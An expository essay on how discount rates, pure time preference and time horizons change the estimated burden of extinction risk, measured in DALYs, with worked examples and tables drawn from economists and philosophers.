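# Discount rates and time horizons in valuing the reduction of catastrophic risk

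## Expected burden, discount rates and the standard case

Catastrophic risk reduction is the effort to lower the probability of events that would kill a large part of humanity or all of it. The usual examples are nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic, and many researchers add a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and charities have to weigh spending on such risks against spending on harms that occur every year, such as malaria and heart disease. These diseases mostly harm people alive now, whereas extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent every life that might have followed, possibly for many centuries.

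Economists account for timing with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay, and a time horizon, the date after which they stop counting benefits. These choices make a fairly small difference to the value of a project whose benefits arrive within ten years, but they can change the estimated value of reducing extinction risk by a factor of thirty, even if everyone agrees on the probability of extinction and the number of people at risk.

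### Counting lost health in years

The commonest unit in public health is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY): one year of healthy life lost to early death or to illness. Murray and Lopez introduced it to a wide audience in 1996 with the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates the harm from every major disease and injury. *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, a chapter of a guide from the World Health Organization (WHO), gives the arithmetic:

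DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years that a person of that age could still expect to live. Years lived with disability are the number of new cases multiplied by how long the condition lasts and by a weight from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. The weight for paraplegia is 0.57, so three years with paraplegia count as about 1.7 lost years. *The State of Health in Jordan, 1990–2023* explains that GBD 2023, the latest round of the study, keeps the same two parts and corrects for people who have several conditions at once. A single unit makes it possible to compare different kinds of harm. Our World in Data's *Burden of disease* gives the example of drowning, which kills but rarely disables, and cataracts, which cause blindness but not death.

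For extinction, the disability part drops out because nobody remains to be ill, and the loss is the number of people multiplied by the years of life each loses. The GBD study counts the years that the dead would have gone on to live, so it excludes people who are never conceived. Including future generations in the loss from extinction therefore extends the DALY beyond its original use, and this extension matters a great deal.

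A catastrophe that has not happened has no death toll to record, so we measure its expected burden, which is its probability in a given year multiplied by the years of healthy life it would destroy. An event with a 1% chance of occurring this year and a toll of 100 million DALYs has an expected burden of 1 million DALYs a year, which can be compared with the burden of a disease that reliably destroys 1 million. Although the event does no harm in most years, ranking by expected burden treats a small chance of a vast loss as equal to the certain loss of the corresponding fraction. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes this way of handling uncertainty as standard but not universally accepted, especially where the probabilities themselves are unclear.

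### From a risk per century to a risk per year

Estimates of extinction risk usually cover a century or some other long period, while disease burdens are reported by year. The two can be compared using the extinction hazard, *h*, which is the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. It is the species-level equivalent of an individual's yearly risk of death, which Quiggin (2007), in *Stern and his critics on discounting and climate change*, puts at around 1% for a typical person.

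Suppose the hazard is the same every year. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and survives a hundred years with probability (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself a hundred times. If *P* is the risk over the century, then

(1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − *P*, and so *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/100)

A 10% risk per century corresponds to an annual hazard of *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105%. Dividing 10% by 100 gives 0.1%, which is slightly too low because the hazard in any year applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred. A hazard of 0.1% a year therefore produces a 9.5% risk over the century. The error from dividing is negligible for risks of this size but larger at the top of the range, where a 50% risk per century corresponds to 0.69% a year and division gives 0.5%.

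A constant annual hazard *h* also determines how long humanity can expect to last. The probability of surviving *t* years is very nearly e^(−*ht*), and the average survival time is 1/*h*. At 0.1% a year, the average is 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is about 37%.

### The discount factor and the Ramsey rule

Greaves introduces discounting with an investment. Someone gives up *k* units of consumption today so that there will be one more unit at a later time *t*. The largest *k* that still makes the exchange worthwhile is the discount factor for that time, and the discount rate is the speed at which the factor falls. With a constant rate *r* the factor is

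*R*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*)

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a unit ten years ahead counts for 0.74 of a unit now. A century ahead it counts for 0.05, and two centuries ahead for 0.0025, which is negligible for most purposes. At 0.1% a year, the figures are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.82. Because the rate is in the exponent, a difference of a few percentage points has little effect after a decade but a very large one after two centuries.

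Where does the rate come from? Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, gives two reasons why a society might discount future consumption. It might be impatient. Or it might expect later generations to be richer, in which case fairness favours giving an extra unit to the poorer people of today. The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, adds the two reasons together:

*r* = ρ + η*g*

Here ρ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. (Many economists write it as δ.) The growth term, η*g*, is the product of *g*, the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η, which measures how quickly the benefit of an extra unit of consumption shrinks as people get richer.

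To derive the rule, assume that the benefit of one more unit to a person who consumes *c* is proportional to *c*^(−η). With η = 1, a person twice as rich gains half as much. If consumption grows at rate *g*, it is e^(*gt*) times as high after *t* years, so the benefit of an extra unit is multiplied by e^(−η*gt*). Pure time preference multiplies it again by e^(−ρ*t*). The product of the two factors is e^(−(ρ + η*g*)*t*), a discount factor with the rate ρ + η*g*.

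Quiggin illustrates the growth term with average world income, which he takes as about $7,000 a person, with a projection of about $100,000 for 2100. If η = 1 and there is no pure time preference, a sacrifice of $70 today is justified only if it adds at least $1,000 to consumption in 2100, since each sum is 1% of income at the time. All of this discounting comes from the rise in income. The growth term often dominates in practice too. In Greaves's table of published inputs, the economist William Nordhaus uses 1% for pure time preference, 2% growth and an η of 2, for a total of 5%, of which four points come from the growth term. A French government report of 2005 uses no pure time preference and still arrives at 4%.

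Neither impatience nor growth covers the possibility that nobody will be around to receive the benefit. As Quiggin observes, an individual has reason to discount next year's pleasures by the chance of dying first, and a society faces a comparable chance from nuclear war or a meteor. If the yearly hazard is *h*, a benefit due at time *t* reaches someone with probability e^(−*ht*). Multiplying by that probability has the same effect as adding *h* to the rate, and the rule becomes

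*r* = ρ + *h* + η*g*

Authors put the extinction hazard under different headings. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year. Greaves lists this rate under pure time preference, although Quiggin explains that it reflects only the possibility of extinction. Dasgupta describes a theory in which the entire time discount rate is a constant hazard of extinction. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "rate of time preference" alone whether it refers to pure time preference or the extinction hazard.

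All of this concerns consumption, which economists measure in money. A richer person gains less from an extra dollar, but not necessarily less from an extra year of life. The life-year discount rate, which applies to future years of life, is therefore ρ + *h* here, with no growth term.

### What an endless stream of life-years is worth

If humanity continues at a constant size of *N* people, it lives *N* life-years every year. Extinction stops the stream. To value what it would stop, take each short interval d*t*, in which people live *N* d*t* life-years, give it the weight e^(−*rt*), and add up from now until a horizon of *H* years:

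∫₀ᴴ *N* e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *N*(1 − e^(−*rH*)) / *r*

*H* is the consequence window, the period over which the evaluator counts the life lost. As *H* lengthens, e^(−*rH*) shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *N*/*r*, so an infinite future has a finite value as long as *r* is above zero. A bond that pays a fixed sum for ever is priced the same way. In a similar example from Quiggin, a dollar a year for a million years is worth a little under $50 today at a discount rate of 2.1%.

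Dividing the formula by *N* gives the value of the future in years of life for the whole present population. Humanity's entire future is worth about 33 such years (1/0.03) at a 3% discount rate and 1,000 at 0.1%.

| Life-year discount rate | First 45 years | First 100 years | First 1,000 years | No horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.1% | 44 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
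| 1% | 36 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 3% | 25 | 32 | 33 | 33 |

*Value of the future, in years of the present population.*

At a discount rate of 3%, the first century accounts for 95% of the value, so the choice between a hundred-year horizon and an infinite one affects only the remaining 5%. The choice of horizon matters much more at 0.1%, where the first century accounts for less than a tenth of the value and even a thousand-year horizon leaves out more than a third.

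Health statisticians used this formula long before anyone applied it to extinction. *The Global Burden of Disease concept* gives it for a single death, with the person's remaining life expectancy in place of *H*, and the original GBD study applied it at 3%. Discounting at that rate had a large effect even within one lifetime. The guide's worked example covers diarrhoea in 21 African countries, where 185,041 boys under five died in a year, each losing about 79 years of life. The total is 14.6 million years of life lost without discounting, compared with the guide's figure of 5.6 million at 3%. A World Bank study of disease priorities also used 3%, and an American expert panel on cost-effectiveness recommended it for both costs and health outcomes, while advising analysts to test how far their results depended on it.

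### The standard case

A fixed example shows the effect of each choice. The standard case has a constant population of 8 billion, an average of 45 remaining years of life for people now alive, and a 0.1% chance of extinction in the coming year.

These are round numbers. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects the same figure for July 2026. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by the end of the century. If it followed that path and then levelled off, the total future burden would rise by roughly 15% at a 3% discount rate and by about a quarter at 0.1%.

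The evidence for the 45 years is thinner. *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* gives Goldstein and Lee's estimate that the 330 million people in the United States in 2020 had an average of 45.8 years left to live, or about 15 billion years in total. The world's population is younger, which raises the average, but people die earlier, which lowers it. GeoRank's *life expectancy* calculator, which uses UN life tables, gives a 30-year-old another 48.0 years. That is close to 45, but it is a figure for one age, not an average over all ages.

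Disease statistics would give a somewhat higher figure, because they measure each death against an ideal lifespan rather than the lifespan people can expect. In the WHO guide's tables, a man who dies at 22 or 23 loses 57.9 years, and one who dies at 37 or 38 loses 43.0. Both the tables and the standard case count each year lost to death as a year of full health. An error of five or ten years in the 45-year figure would change the burden by 10 or 20% if only living people count, but would not change it if the count covers the whole future.

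The 0.1% chance is an illustration, close to the yearly equivalent of 10% a century. The case says nothing about which catastrophe carries it.

Take first an evaluator who counts only the people now alive and does not discount. Extinction would destroy 8 billion × 45 = 360 billion years of life, and a 0.1% chance of that is an expected burden of 360 million DALYs a year. Now let the count include everyone who would ever live, at a rate of 3%. The loss is 8 billion ÷ 0.03, or about 267 billion life-years, and the expected burden is about 267 million DALYs. It has gone down, although this count takes in all future generations as well as the living, because 33 discounted years are fewer than 45 undiscounted ones. At 0.1% the loss is 8 billion ÷ 0.001 = 8 trillion life-years and the expected burden is 8 billion DALYs, thirty times the figure at 3%. (The rate of 0.1% and the 0.1% chance of extinction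 are separate inputs here, and either could change without the other.)

It helps to vary the rate and the people separately.

| Life-year discount rate | Living people only | All future people as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 360 million | no limit |
| 0.1% | 352 million | 8 billion |
| 3% | 198 million | 267 million |

*Expected burden in the standard case, in DALYs a year. The discounted figures for living people assume that each has exactly 45 years left; the real spread of ages would lower them slightly.*

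The discount rate is secondary for an evaluator who counts only people alive today, since raising it from 0% to 3% cuts the burden by slightly less than half. Future generations are secondary if the evaluator already discounts at 3%, because including all of them adds only about a third. The burden reaches the billions only when the evaluator uses a low rate and counts a long future. People who argue about one of these choices without stating what they assume about the other can therefore misunderstand each other, even when each is right under their own assumption.

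Probability and population are the same throughout the table, so the spread comes from other assumptions. An evaluator has to decide whether wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, which sets ρ, and whether the discount rate should also include *h*, the hazard that humanity will not be there to live those years. The evaluator also has to choose the period in which the catastrophe must occur to be counted, here one year, and the period over which lost life adds to the total, which may be unlimited.

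## Pure time preference and the arguments over it

In the standard model, an evaluator multiplies the wellbeing of everyone alive at time *t* by a weight Δ(*t*) and adds up the results over all times. Pure time preference is the proportional rate at which the weight falls:

ρ = −(dΔ/d*t*) / Δ

Greaves illustrates the choice of rate with two equally deserving people who have the same psychology and circumstances, except that one has a headache this year and the other has one in a century. Curing either headache is worth the same if ρ is zero, but curing the later one is worth less under any positive ρ.

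Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, assesses the arguments for pure time preference separately from those for the growth term. If we learned that people in 2126 would be exactly as rich as we are, the growth term would disappear but any pure time preference would remain. Uncertainty is also separate from pure time preference. A benefit with a 10% chance of never arriving is worth 10% less because of that risk, whether it is due tomorrow or in a century.

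Impatience within one life is easy to confuse with pure time preference between generations. Someone who takes a holiday this year instead of a better one next year bears the loss herself, whereas a government that discounts the wellbeing of people born in 2200 imposes the loss on others. The New Zealand Treasury (2024) points out that the usual derivation of the Ramsey rule assumes the same rate in both cases, and sees no ethical basis for this assumption. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* defends using the same rate because different rates lead to strongly counterintuitive results, but adds that both could plausibly be zero.

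People seem to treat their own future differently from other people's, so their impatience in private life is poor evidence of how they weigh the futures of others. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient about their own lives discounted less in questions of public policy. Another survey, by Bechtel and colleagues, found no correlation between private impatience and support for four future-oriented policies.

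### The case for a zero rate

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued for a zero rate in the nineteenth century. So did Frank Ramsey, in the 1928 paper that gave economists the Ramsey rule, where he called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The value of a benefit depends on what it does for the person who receives it, and on facts about her such as need or desert.
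2. The date at which she lives does not, by itself, change any of this.
3. Equal benefits to people who are alike in these respects therefore have equal value at any date, and ρ is zero.

The argument does not depend on utilitarianism. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, notes that John Rawls, the best-known twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. Few people would claim that a birth date makes anyone needier or more deserving. Most of the disagreement concerns the first premise, because how much a benefit should matter to us may also depend on our relationship to the person who gets it.

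The economist Tyler Cowen, who also wrote on discounting with the philosopher Derek Parfit, reached the same conclusion from the Pareto principle, under which a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. In Greaves's version of the argument, Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and everyone else would fare the same. If her life would contain 100 units of wellbeing now or 110 a hundred years later, the later life is better by the Pareto principle. At a pure time preference of 3%, however, those 110 units count as about 5, so the evaluator prefers the life that is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else. The case is hypothetical, but it shows that pure time preference conflicts with the Pareto principle.

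John Broome, a philosopher and economist, asks whether ρ also applies to the past. If it does, a death two hundred years ago was worse than a death today, by a factor of about 370 at 3%. If ρ applies only to the future, an evaluator's judgements change as time passes. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who values a doughnut 60% less for each day he has to wait but values past and present doughnuts fully. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (worth 0.4) to two on Wednesday (worth 0.32). By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two, and he could have predicted this regret on Monday. Greaves considers predictable regret a milder fault than planning something that one knows one will later try to undo.

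Pure time preference can greatly reduce the weight given to a distant catastrophe. Suppose that an event 200 years from now is certain to kill 8 billion people unless it is prevented. At a pure time preference of 3%, compounded yearly, it counts as 8 billion ÷ 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 22 million deaths today (20 million with continuous discounting). A planner who could prevent either this event or a disaster that will kill 25 million people this year would have to prevent the smaller one. Neither growth nor uncertainty can justify this choice, since the loss is in lives and is certain to occur without intervention.

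Many people will find that unacceptable, but the example is mainly an argument against a constant rate as high as 3%. At 1% the same event counts as 1.1 billion deaths today, and at 0.5% as almost 3 billion. The example also doesn't rule out a weight that falls for a few generations and then levels off.

### Interest rates and public opinion

The Stern Review set pure time preference at zero, apart from 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction. Nordhaus objected that the zero rate came from "the British utilitarian tradition" and that Stern had taken the lofty view of a planner for the whole world. He wanted the discount rate to match how people actually save and invest. Mogensen replies that Nordhaus also takes a world planner's view in his own climate model, since it calculates a carbon tax for the entire globe.

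Proponents of the market argument infer pure time preference from the interest rate, which reflects how much future consumption people require in return for giving up a unit today. They hold that a democratic government should make the same trade on people's behalf. To find ρ, the rate of pure time preference, they subtract the growth term (η times the growth rate) from the market rate. If the market return is 5%, growth is 2% and η is 2, then ρ is 5 − (2 × 2) = 1%.

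That calculation needs a value for η, which the interest rate does not supply. A 5% return is compatible with an η of 1 and a ρ of 3%, or with an η of 2.5 and a ρ of zero. Both pairs give the same total rate for discounting money, but the choice between them enormously changes the value of the future in life-years, where only ρ and the extinction hazard count.

There are also doubts about the market rate itself, because people who are not yet born do not lend or borrow, and private investors ignore costs and benefits that fall on others. Greaves calls the assumption that private and social returns are equal "wildly implausible". The market return does matter for choosing between investments, since a project that earns 2% is a poor use of money that could earn 5% elsewhere. But choosing between two ways of helping the future requires no view on whether future people count for less.

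A government could instead ask people directly how they value future lives. Lloyd discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick in which people's answers varied with the question. Respondents said a programme would have to save a median of 324 lives in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, which is equivalent to discounting at 1.2% a year. In response to another question, 54% preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, which makes sense only with a discount rate of at least 0.8% a year.

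Yet 64% said that a death from pollution a century from now was as bad as one next year, and 80% preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present one. Frederick warned that asking people to trade present lives for future ones may lead them to think that future lives are worth less, and that they may doubt whether a distant benefit will arrive. Even someone who thinks that governments should follow public preferences would struggle to derive a single discount rate from these answers.

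### Favouring the generations closest to us

Mogensen sees a gap in the argument from impartiality. A man may care more about his wife than about strangers without believing that strangers matter less, or that everyone else should put her first. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they depend on who is choosing. Several economists, including Kenneth Arrow, Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn, have suggested that the living may have such reasons to favour the generations closest to them. Stern rejected a positive rate but thought this was the only ethical argument for one that had some force.

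Mogensen calls his version discounting for kinship, because our ties weaken with each generation, from our children to our grandchildren and onward. But these ties give a family no reason to prefer other people's children to other people's grandchildren, so the argument seems unable to produce a discount rate for the whole world. Mogensen answers with an imagined rescue. Two women see three people drowning: one woman's son, the other's daughter and a stranger. They can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither woman has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have reason to favour the next generation as a whole. Mogensen thinks this could apply to decisions that need international cooperation, such as climate policy and the regulation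 of risks from AI, although he leaves open what makes humanity a group with reasons of its own.

Parfit raised two objections to using kinship in this way. The first is that special relationships make no difference when we are inflicting grave harm. Mogensen replies that most people would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. The second objection, which is stronger, concerns the shape of the discount. Kinship adds to the concern we owe to anyone, so a descendant whose tie to us has faded completely still counts as much as a stranger does. The weight we give to descendants must therefore level off above zero, whereas any constant positive discount rate keeps shrinking it toward zero.

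A simple case shows how far this is from a constant rate. Suppose that a stranger counts for a tenth as much as one of us, and that the extra weight due to kinship halves with every generation of 30 years. The weight of people living *t* years ahead is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−*t*/30)

This weight falls by 2.1% a year at first, 1.1% a year after a century and 0.2% a year after two centuries. The halving is an assumption, since family ties need not weaken by the same proportion at each step.

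Mogensen accepts that the rate must decline and uses the comparison with strangers to limit how far future people can be discounted. At a constant 1.5%, people living 500 years from now have a weight of 1/1,710. To justify that weight, we would have to care more about a benefit to one of us than about the same benefit to 1,710 strangers alive today, which he considers excessive. He suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500. This minimum is still so low that a 3% rate takes 210 years to reach it, so even the figure of 22 million deaths for the catastrophe 200 years away would be just within the limit.

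Lloyd defends a bolder view, that closeness in time strengthens our duties even between people with no family tie. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in another town in seventy years. Many people Lloyd asked would save the 5,000. This evidence is informal and supports only a small discount, because an annual rate just under 0.3% is enough to make 6,000 lives in seventy years count for less than 5,000 now. Lloyd argues that people who are close in time can affect much the same part of the future, and that this shared position creates an obligation as friendship does. The case also concerns a duty to save people who would otherwise die, while most of the loss from extinction consists of people who would never be born.

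Lloyd agrees that the weight needs a floor. Without one, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people after some future date, and he finds this extremely implausible however distant that date is.

If the weight given to future welfare levels off with distance in time, priorities can reverse. Two possible disasters that are both centuries away have almost the same weight, so we should prevent the larger. As they approach, the earlier one gains weight faster, and our descendants may have reason to prevent that one instead. Broome regards such incoherence as incompatible with rational policy. Mogensen replies that later generations are different people with different ties, so we should not expect them to agree with us.

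A more basic reply, which Greaves finds in Cowen and Parfit among others, is that being allowed to favour our own children does not make their wellbeing more valuable. We can keep ρ at zero when we measure a loss and decide separately how much anyone must give up to prevent it. This approach seems to suit expected burden better, because disease statistics count a year of life equally in every country even though governments and families favour their own. It would be odd to ignore partiality among the living but include it between generations.

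### How much would a zero rate require us to save?

Arrow objected to a zero rate because he calculated that, under plausible conditions, it would require people alive today to save at least two thirds of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

The Ramsey rule shows where such a figure can come from. Suppose that capital earns a constant return *r* for ever, and that capital and consumption grow together at rate *g*. On the best path *r* = ρ + η*g*, so *g* = (*r* − ρ)/η. An economy with capital *K* has an income of *rK* and must reinvest *gK* to keep growing at that rate. The share of income it saves is therefore

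*s* = *g*/*r* = (1 − ρ/*r*)/η

If the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is zero, the share is 1/η, which is two thirds if η is 1.5. If the return on capital is 5%, a ρ of 1.5% reduces the share to 47%, and a ρ of 3% reduces it to 27%.

But raising η also works. An η of 3 reduces the share to a third with no pure time preference. Greaves reports that some economists, including Dasgupta, draw this conclusion from Arrow's result, and that others point to technical progress, which makes later generations richer without so much saving. The choice of remedy matters here because η does not affect the life-year discount rate, so someone who avoids extreme saving by raising η has no reason to discount future years of life.

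The objection may also be about duty rather than value. We can agree that a benefit to later people is worth as much as the same benefit to us and still deny that we must make every sacrifice that would increase the total. Economic saving is an especially hard case for a zero rate because it takes from people alive now to benefit people who will probably be richer. Protection from extinction is different, since without it those later people would not exist.

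### Infinitely many generations

If humanity lasts for ever and every generation counts equally, total wellbeing may be infinite whatever we do, in which case we cannot compare policies by their totals. The problem remains even if we don't add up wellbeing. Suppose that, in an endless series of generations, every odd-numbered one does well and every even-numbered one does badly. Raising a single badly-off generation to the level of the good ones is an improvement by the Pareto principle, since one generation gains and none loses. But both histories contain infinitely many good generations and infinitely many bad ones, so we can turn one into the other just by rearranging the dates. Anyone who thinks that dates never matter, however many generations change places, therefore has to call the two histories equally good, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

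Greaves cites several theorems of this kind, by Tjalling Koopmans (1960), Peter Diamond (1965) and Larry Epstein (1986), which show that equal treatment of generations conflicts with other conditions that seem reasonable for a ranking. Many of these results rely on continuity, which roughly means that very small changes in wellbeing should not cause a jump in the ranking. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that a complete ranking can treat all generations equally if we weaken continuity and keep the other conditions.

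These theorems give little support for a rate large enough to matter. Dasgupta replies that any positive number satisfies them, even one far too small to affect a decision. In the standard case, a ρ of 0.001% would lower the value of the future by about 1%. The problem also does not arise in that case, because the extinction hazard keeps the total finite even when ρ is zero.

### What economists and philosophers choose

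*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists who had published on social discounting in leading journals. Of 627 potential experts, 180 gave a figure for pure time preference. Their answers ranged from 0 to 8%, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% of the economists chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore could not confirm a statement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero.

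Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to 46 philosophers. Of these, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions received as few as 10 answers. The median for pure time preference was 0% and the mean 0.9%. About 64% of the philosophers who answered chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. Lloyd quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that philosophers are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting a positive rate. The survey suggests that a clear majority reject it and some dissent, although the sample is too small to say how many.

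Both surveys probably overstate pure time preference in the strict sense. Respondents who explained a positive rate most often mentioned the risk that society will not survive, and one economist proposed about 0.2% for catastrophic risk. This risk is a reason to include an extinction hazard, but someone who counted it as pure time preference could still believe that when something happens has no moral importance. Only ten economists and seven philosophers commented on this part of the survey, so we cannot tell how much counting the risk this way raised the medians.

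### The effect on the standard case

In the standard case, where the discount rate includes an extinction hazard *h* of 0.1% a year, the expected burden for all future people is 8 million ÷ (ρ + *h*) DALYs a year.

| Pure time preference | Life-year discount rate | Living people only | All future people as well | Share of the future's value in the first century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 352 million | 8 billion | 10% |
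| 0.5% | 0.6% | 315 million | 1.3 billion | 45% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 284 million | 727 million | 67% |
| 3% | 3.1% | 194 million | 258 million | 95% |

*Expected burden in DALYs a year, with* h *at 0.1%. The figures for living people assume that each has exactly 45 years left.*

Raising ρ from 0 to 1% divides the burden for all future people by 11, while raising it from 1% to 3% divides it by less than 3. The first fraction of a percentage point matters most because the hazard is so small that a ρ of only 0.1% would halve the burden. The half-percentage-point gap between the median economist and the median philosopher therefore changes the burden by a factor of six.

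A weight based on kinship gives quite different results depending on its floor, the minimum weight given to distant descendants. Suppose again that the extra weight for kinship halves every 30 years. With no floor, the expected burden is 332 million DALYs a year. Mogensen's minimum of 1/500 raises it only to 347 million. If distant descendants count for a tenth as much as we do, it is 1.1 billion, and if they count for half as much, it is 4.2 billion. Someone who favours nearer generations can therefore arrive at almost any figure in the table, depending mainly on how much they think a complete stranger counts.

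## Discounting money and discounting years of life

Greaves's *Discounting future health* puts the discount rates in government guidelines for rich countries at roughly 3 to 7% a year. These rates are for money, and the growth term usually accounts for much of their size. An evaluator who applies such a rate to the standard case therefore treats a year of life in 2126 as worth less partly because the person living it will be rich.

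Greaves argues that the growth term has no counterpart for health, because health economists define the DALY and the closely related quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) so that each unit represents roughly the same amount of wellbeing. An extra healthy year therefore benefits a society that already has many about as much as a society that has few.

Even ordinary goods don't all have the same discount rate. If rice is scarce today and will soon be plentiful, while beans will become only slightly easier to get, rice should have a higher discount rate than beans. The discount rate for "money" is an average over many such goods, and Greaves sees no reason in principle why the rate for health should match it.

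### How the growth term cancels

The same point holds if we express the value of life in money. Suppose that a year of healthy life provides an amount of wellbeing *v*, whatever the person's income. An extra dollar provides wellbeing in proportion to *c*^(−η), where *c* is consumption. The money value of a life-year, *V*, is the first amount divided by the second:

*V* = *v* / *c*^(−η) = *v* *c*^η

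If consumption grows at rate *g*, *V* grows at η*g*. Discounting *V* at the full money rate of ρ + *h* + η*g* gives a net discount rate of ρ + *h*, because the two η*g* terms cancel.

With growth of 2% a year, an η of 1, no pure time preference and an extinction hazard of 0.1%, the discount rate for money is 2.1%. If people today value a year of life at $100,000, people a century from now, who will be 7.4 times as rich, will value it at about $739,000. Discounted at 2.1%, this is worth about $90,500 today, the same as the original $100,000 discounted at 0.1%. An analyst who uses the money rate but keeps the value of a life-year at $100,000 gets only $12,200.

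Analysts can therefore correctly discount either life-years at the lower rate or their rising money value at the full rate. It is a mistake to apply the full rate to a fixed money value. Trachtenberg argues that American cost-benefit analysis neglects the rise in what people will pay for health and safety, and that including it would offset the discount on future lives, "perhaps completely". Viscusi, in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, instead defends a single riskless rate of return for all effects, because special rates for later generations produce inconsistencies. But he also offers a method for valuing lives at different dates, so the two positions need not lead to very different figures.

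The growth term cancels fully only if the money value of life rises fast enough. If it rises by ε% for each 1% rise in income, the rate that remains on life-years is

ρ + *h* + (η − ε)*g*

With an η of 2 and an ε of 1, half of the growth term remains, so the discount rate on life-years is 2.1%. The expected burden in the standard case then falls from 8 billion DALYs a year to 381 million, a large effect for a parameter that discussions of extinction rarely mention. Taken literally, though, these values imply that a year of life gives half as much wellbeing to someone who is twice as rich, which is hard to believe. A high η makes more sense if it partly reflects priority for people who are worse off.

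The growth term also explains only part of a high money discount rate. In an example from Sunstein and Rowell (2007), a 10% discount rate justifies spending only $581 today to save a life 100 years from now, if that life is valued at $8 million. If the value of life rose by 2% a year, the figure would still be only about $4,200.

### Priority for people with shorter lives

*To Discount or Not to Discount?* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2020) develops the idea of priority for the worse off. It measures a person's wellbeing as length of life multiplied by the utility of yearly consumption, so an extra year is worth more to a richer person. Simply adding up wellbeing then gives a negative discount rate on life-years, because later, richer people get more out of each year.

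Aversion to inequality pushes the other way. If *a* measures its strength, *g*ₗ is the growth of lifespans and *g*ᵤ the growth of the utility of consumption, the rate on life-years is

*a* *g*ₗ + (*a* − 1)*g*ᵤ

When *a* is 1, consumption no longer affects the rate, which equals the growth rate of lifespans. World life expectancy rose from 34 years in 1913 to 70 in 2012, or about 0.7% a year, and Fleurbaey and Zuber expect slower growth from now on. They think the move from 3% to zero in disease statistics is probably an improvement, but they would also like to see results at a low positive rate such as 1%.

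That seems reasonable for diseases, where most of the lost years fall within one lifetime, but it doesn't justify a constant rate over the whole future. Adding 0.7% to the extinction hazard in the standard case would cut the burden from 8 billion to 1 billion DALYs, but lifespans growing at that pace would exceed 2,000 years within five centuries. If lifespans instead rise from 70 years to 100 and stop, then with *a* at 1, a life-year in the far future counts for 70% of one today, and the burden never falls below 5.6 billion DALYs. Lifespans do not grow in the standard case, so this reason for discounting doesn't apply there.

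Greaves rejects pure time preference for health but still accepts a positive discount rate for two practical reasons. First, a simple model may overstate a later benefit, because a hospital meant to provide follow-up care may close or a better treatment may arrive anyway. Second, healthy people work and help others, which is more useful the earlier it happens. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finds the second reason the most appealing, but Giving What We Can's *What values do we need keep in mind about DALY part I* (2015) reports that Toby Ord and Robert Wiblin suspect most of the benefit stays with the patient.

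Neither reason does much to lower the loss from extinction. Better medicine may cure a future illness, but it cannot bring back the dead. Greaves concludes that uncertainty justifies discounting lost years only up to the date of death, except for the chance that humanity would have died out before the person could have lived them. The years lost to extinction all come after death, so only this exception applies to them. An evaluator can count economic output separately from the years of life.

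### Is it always better to wait?

If we discount life-years at a lower rate than money, it can seem best never to spend anything on health. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983) made this the leading argument for using the same rate for both.

Suppose that a health service has $1 million and can save a year of life for every $1,000 it spends. It can save 1,000 life-years now, or invest the money at 5% and have $2.65 million in 20 years, enough to save 2,653 life-years at the same price. With a 1% discount rate on life-years, these are worth 2,174 life-years today, so waiting is better. But the same reasoning applies again after 20 years, since waiting another 20 raises the present value to about 4,700, and so the health service never treats anyone. If life-years are also discounted at 5%, the present value is 1,000 whenever the health service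 spends the money, and it has no reason to wait.

The result depends on how the cost of saving life changes. Delay is worthwhile only if the return on investment exceeds the growth in the cost per life-year plus the discount rate on life-years. Keeler and Cretin likewise require that the ability to produce the health benefit not fall too quickly.

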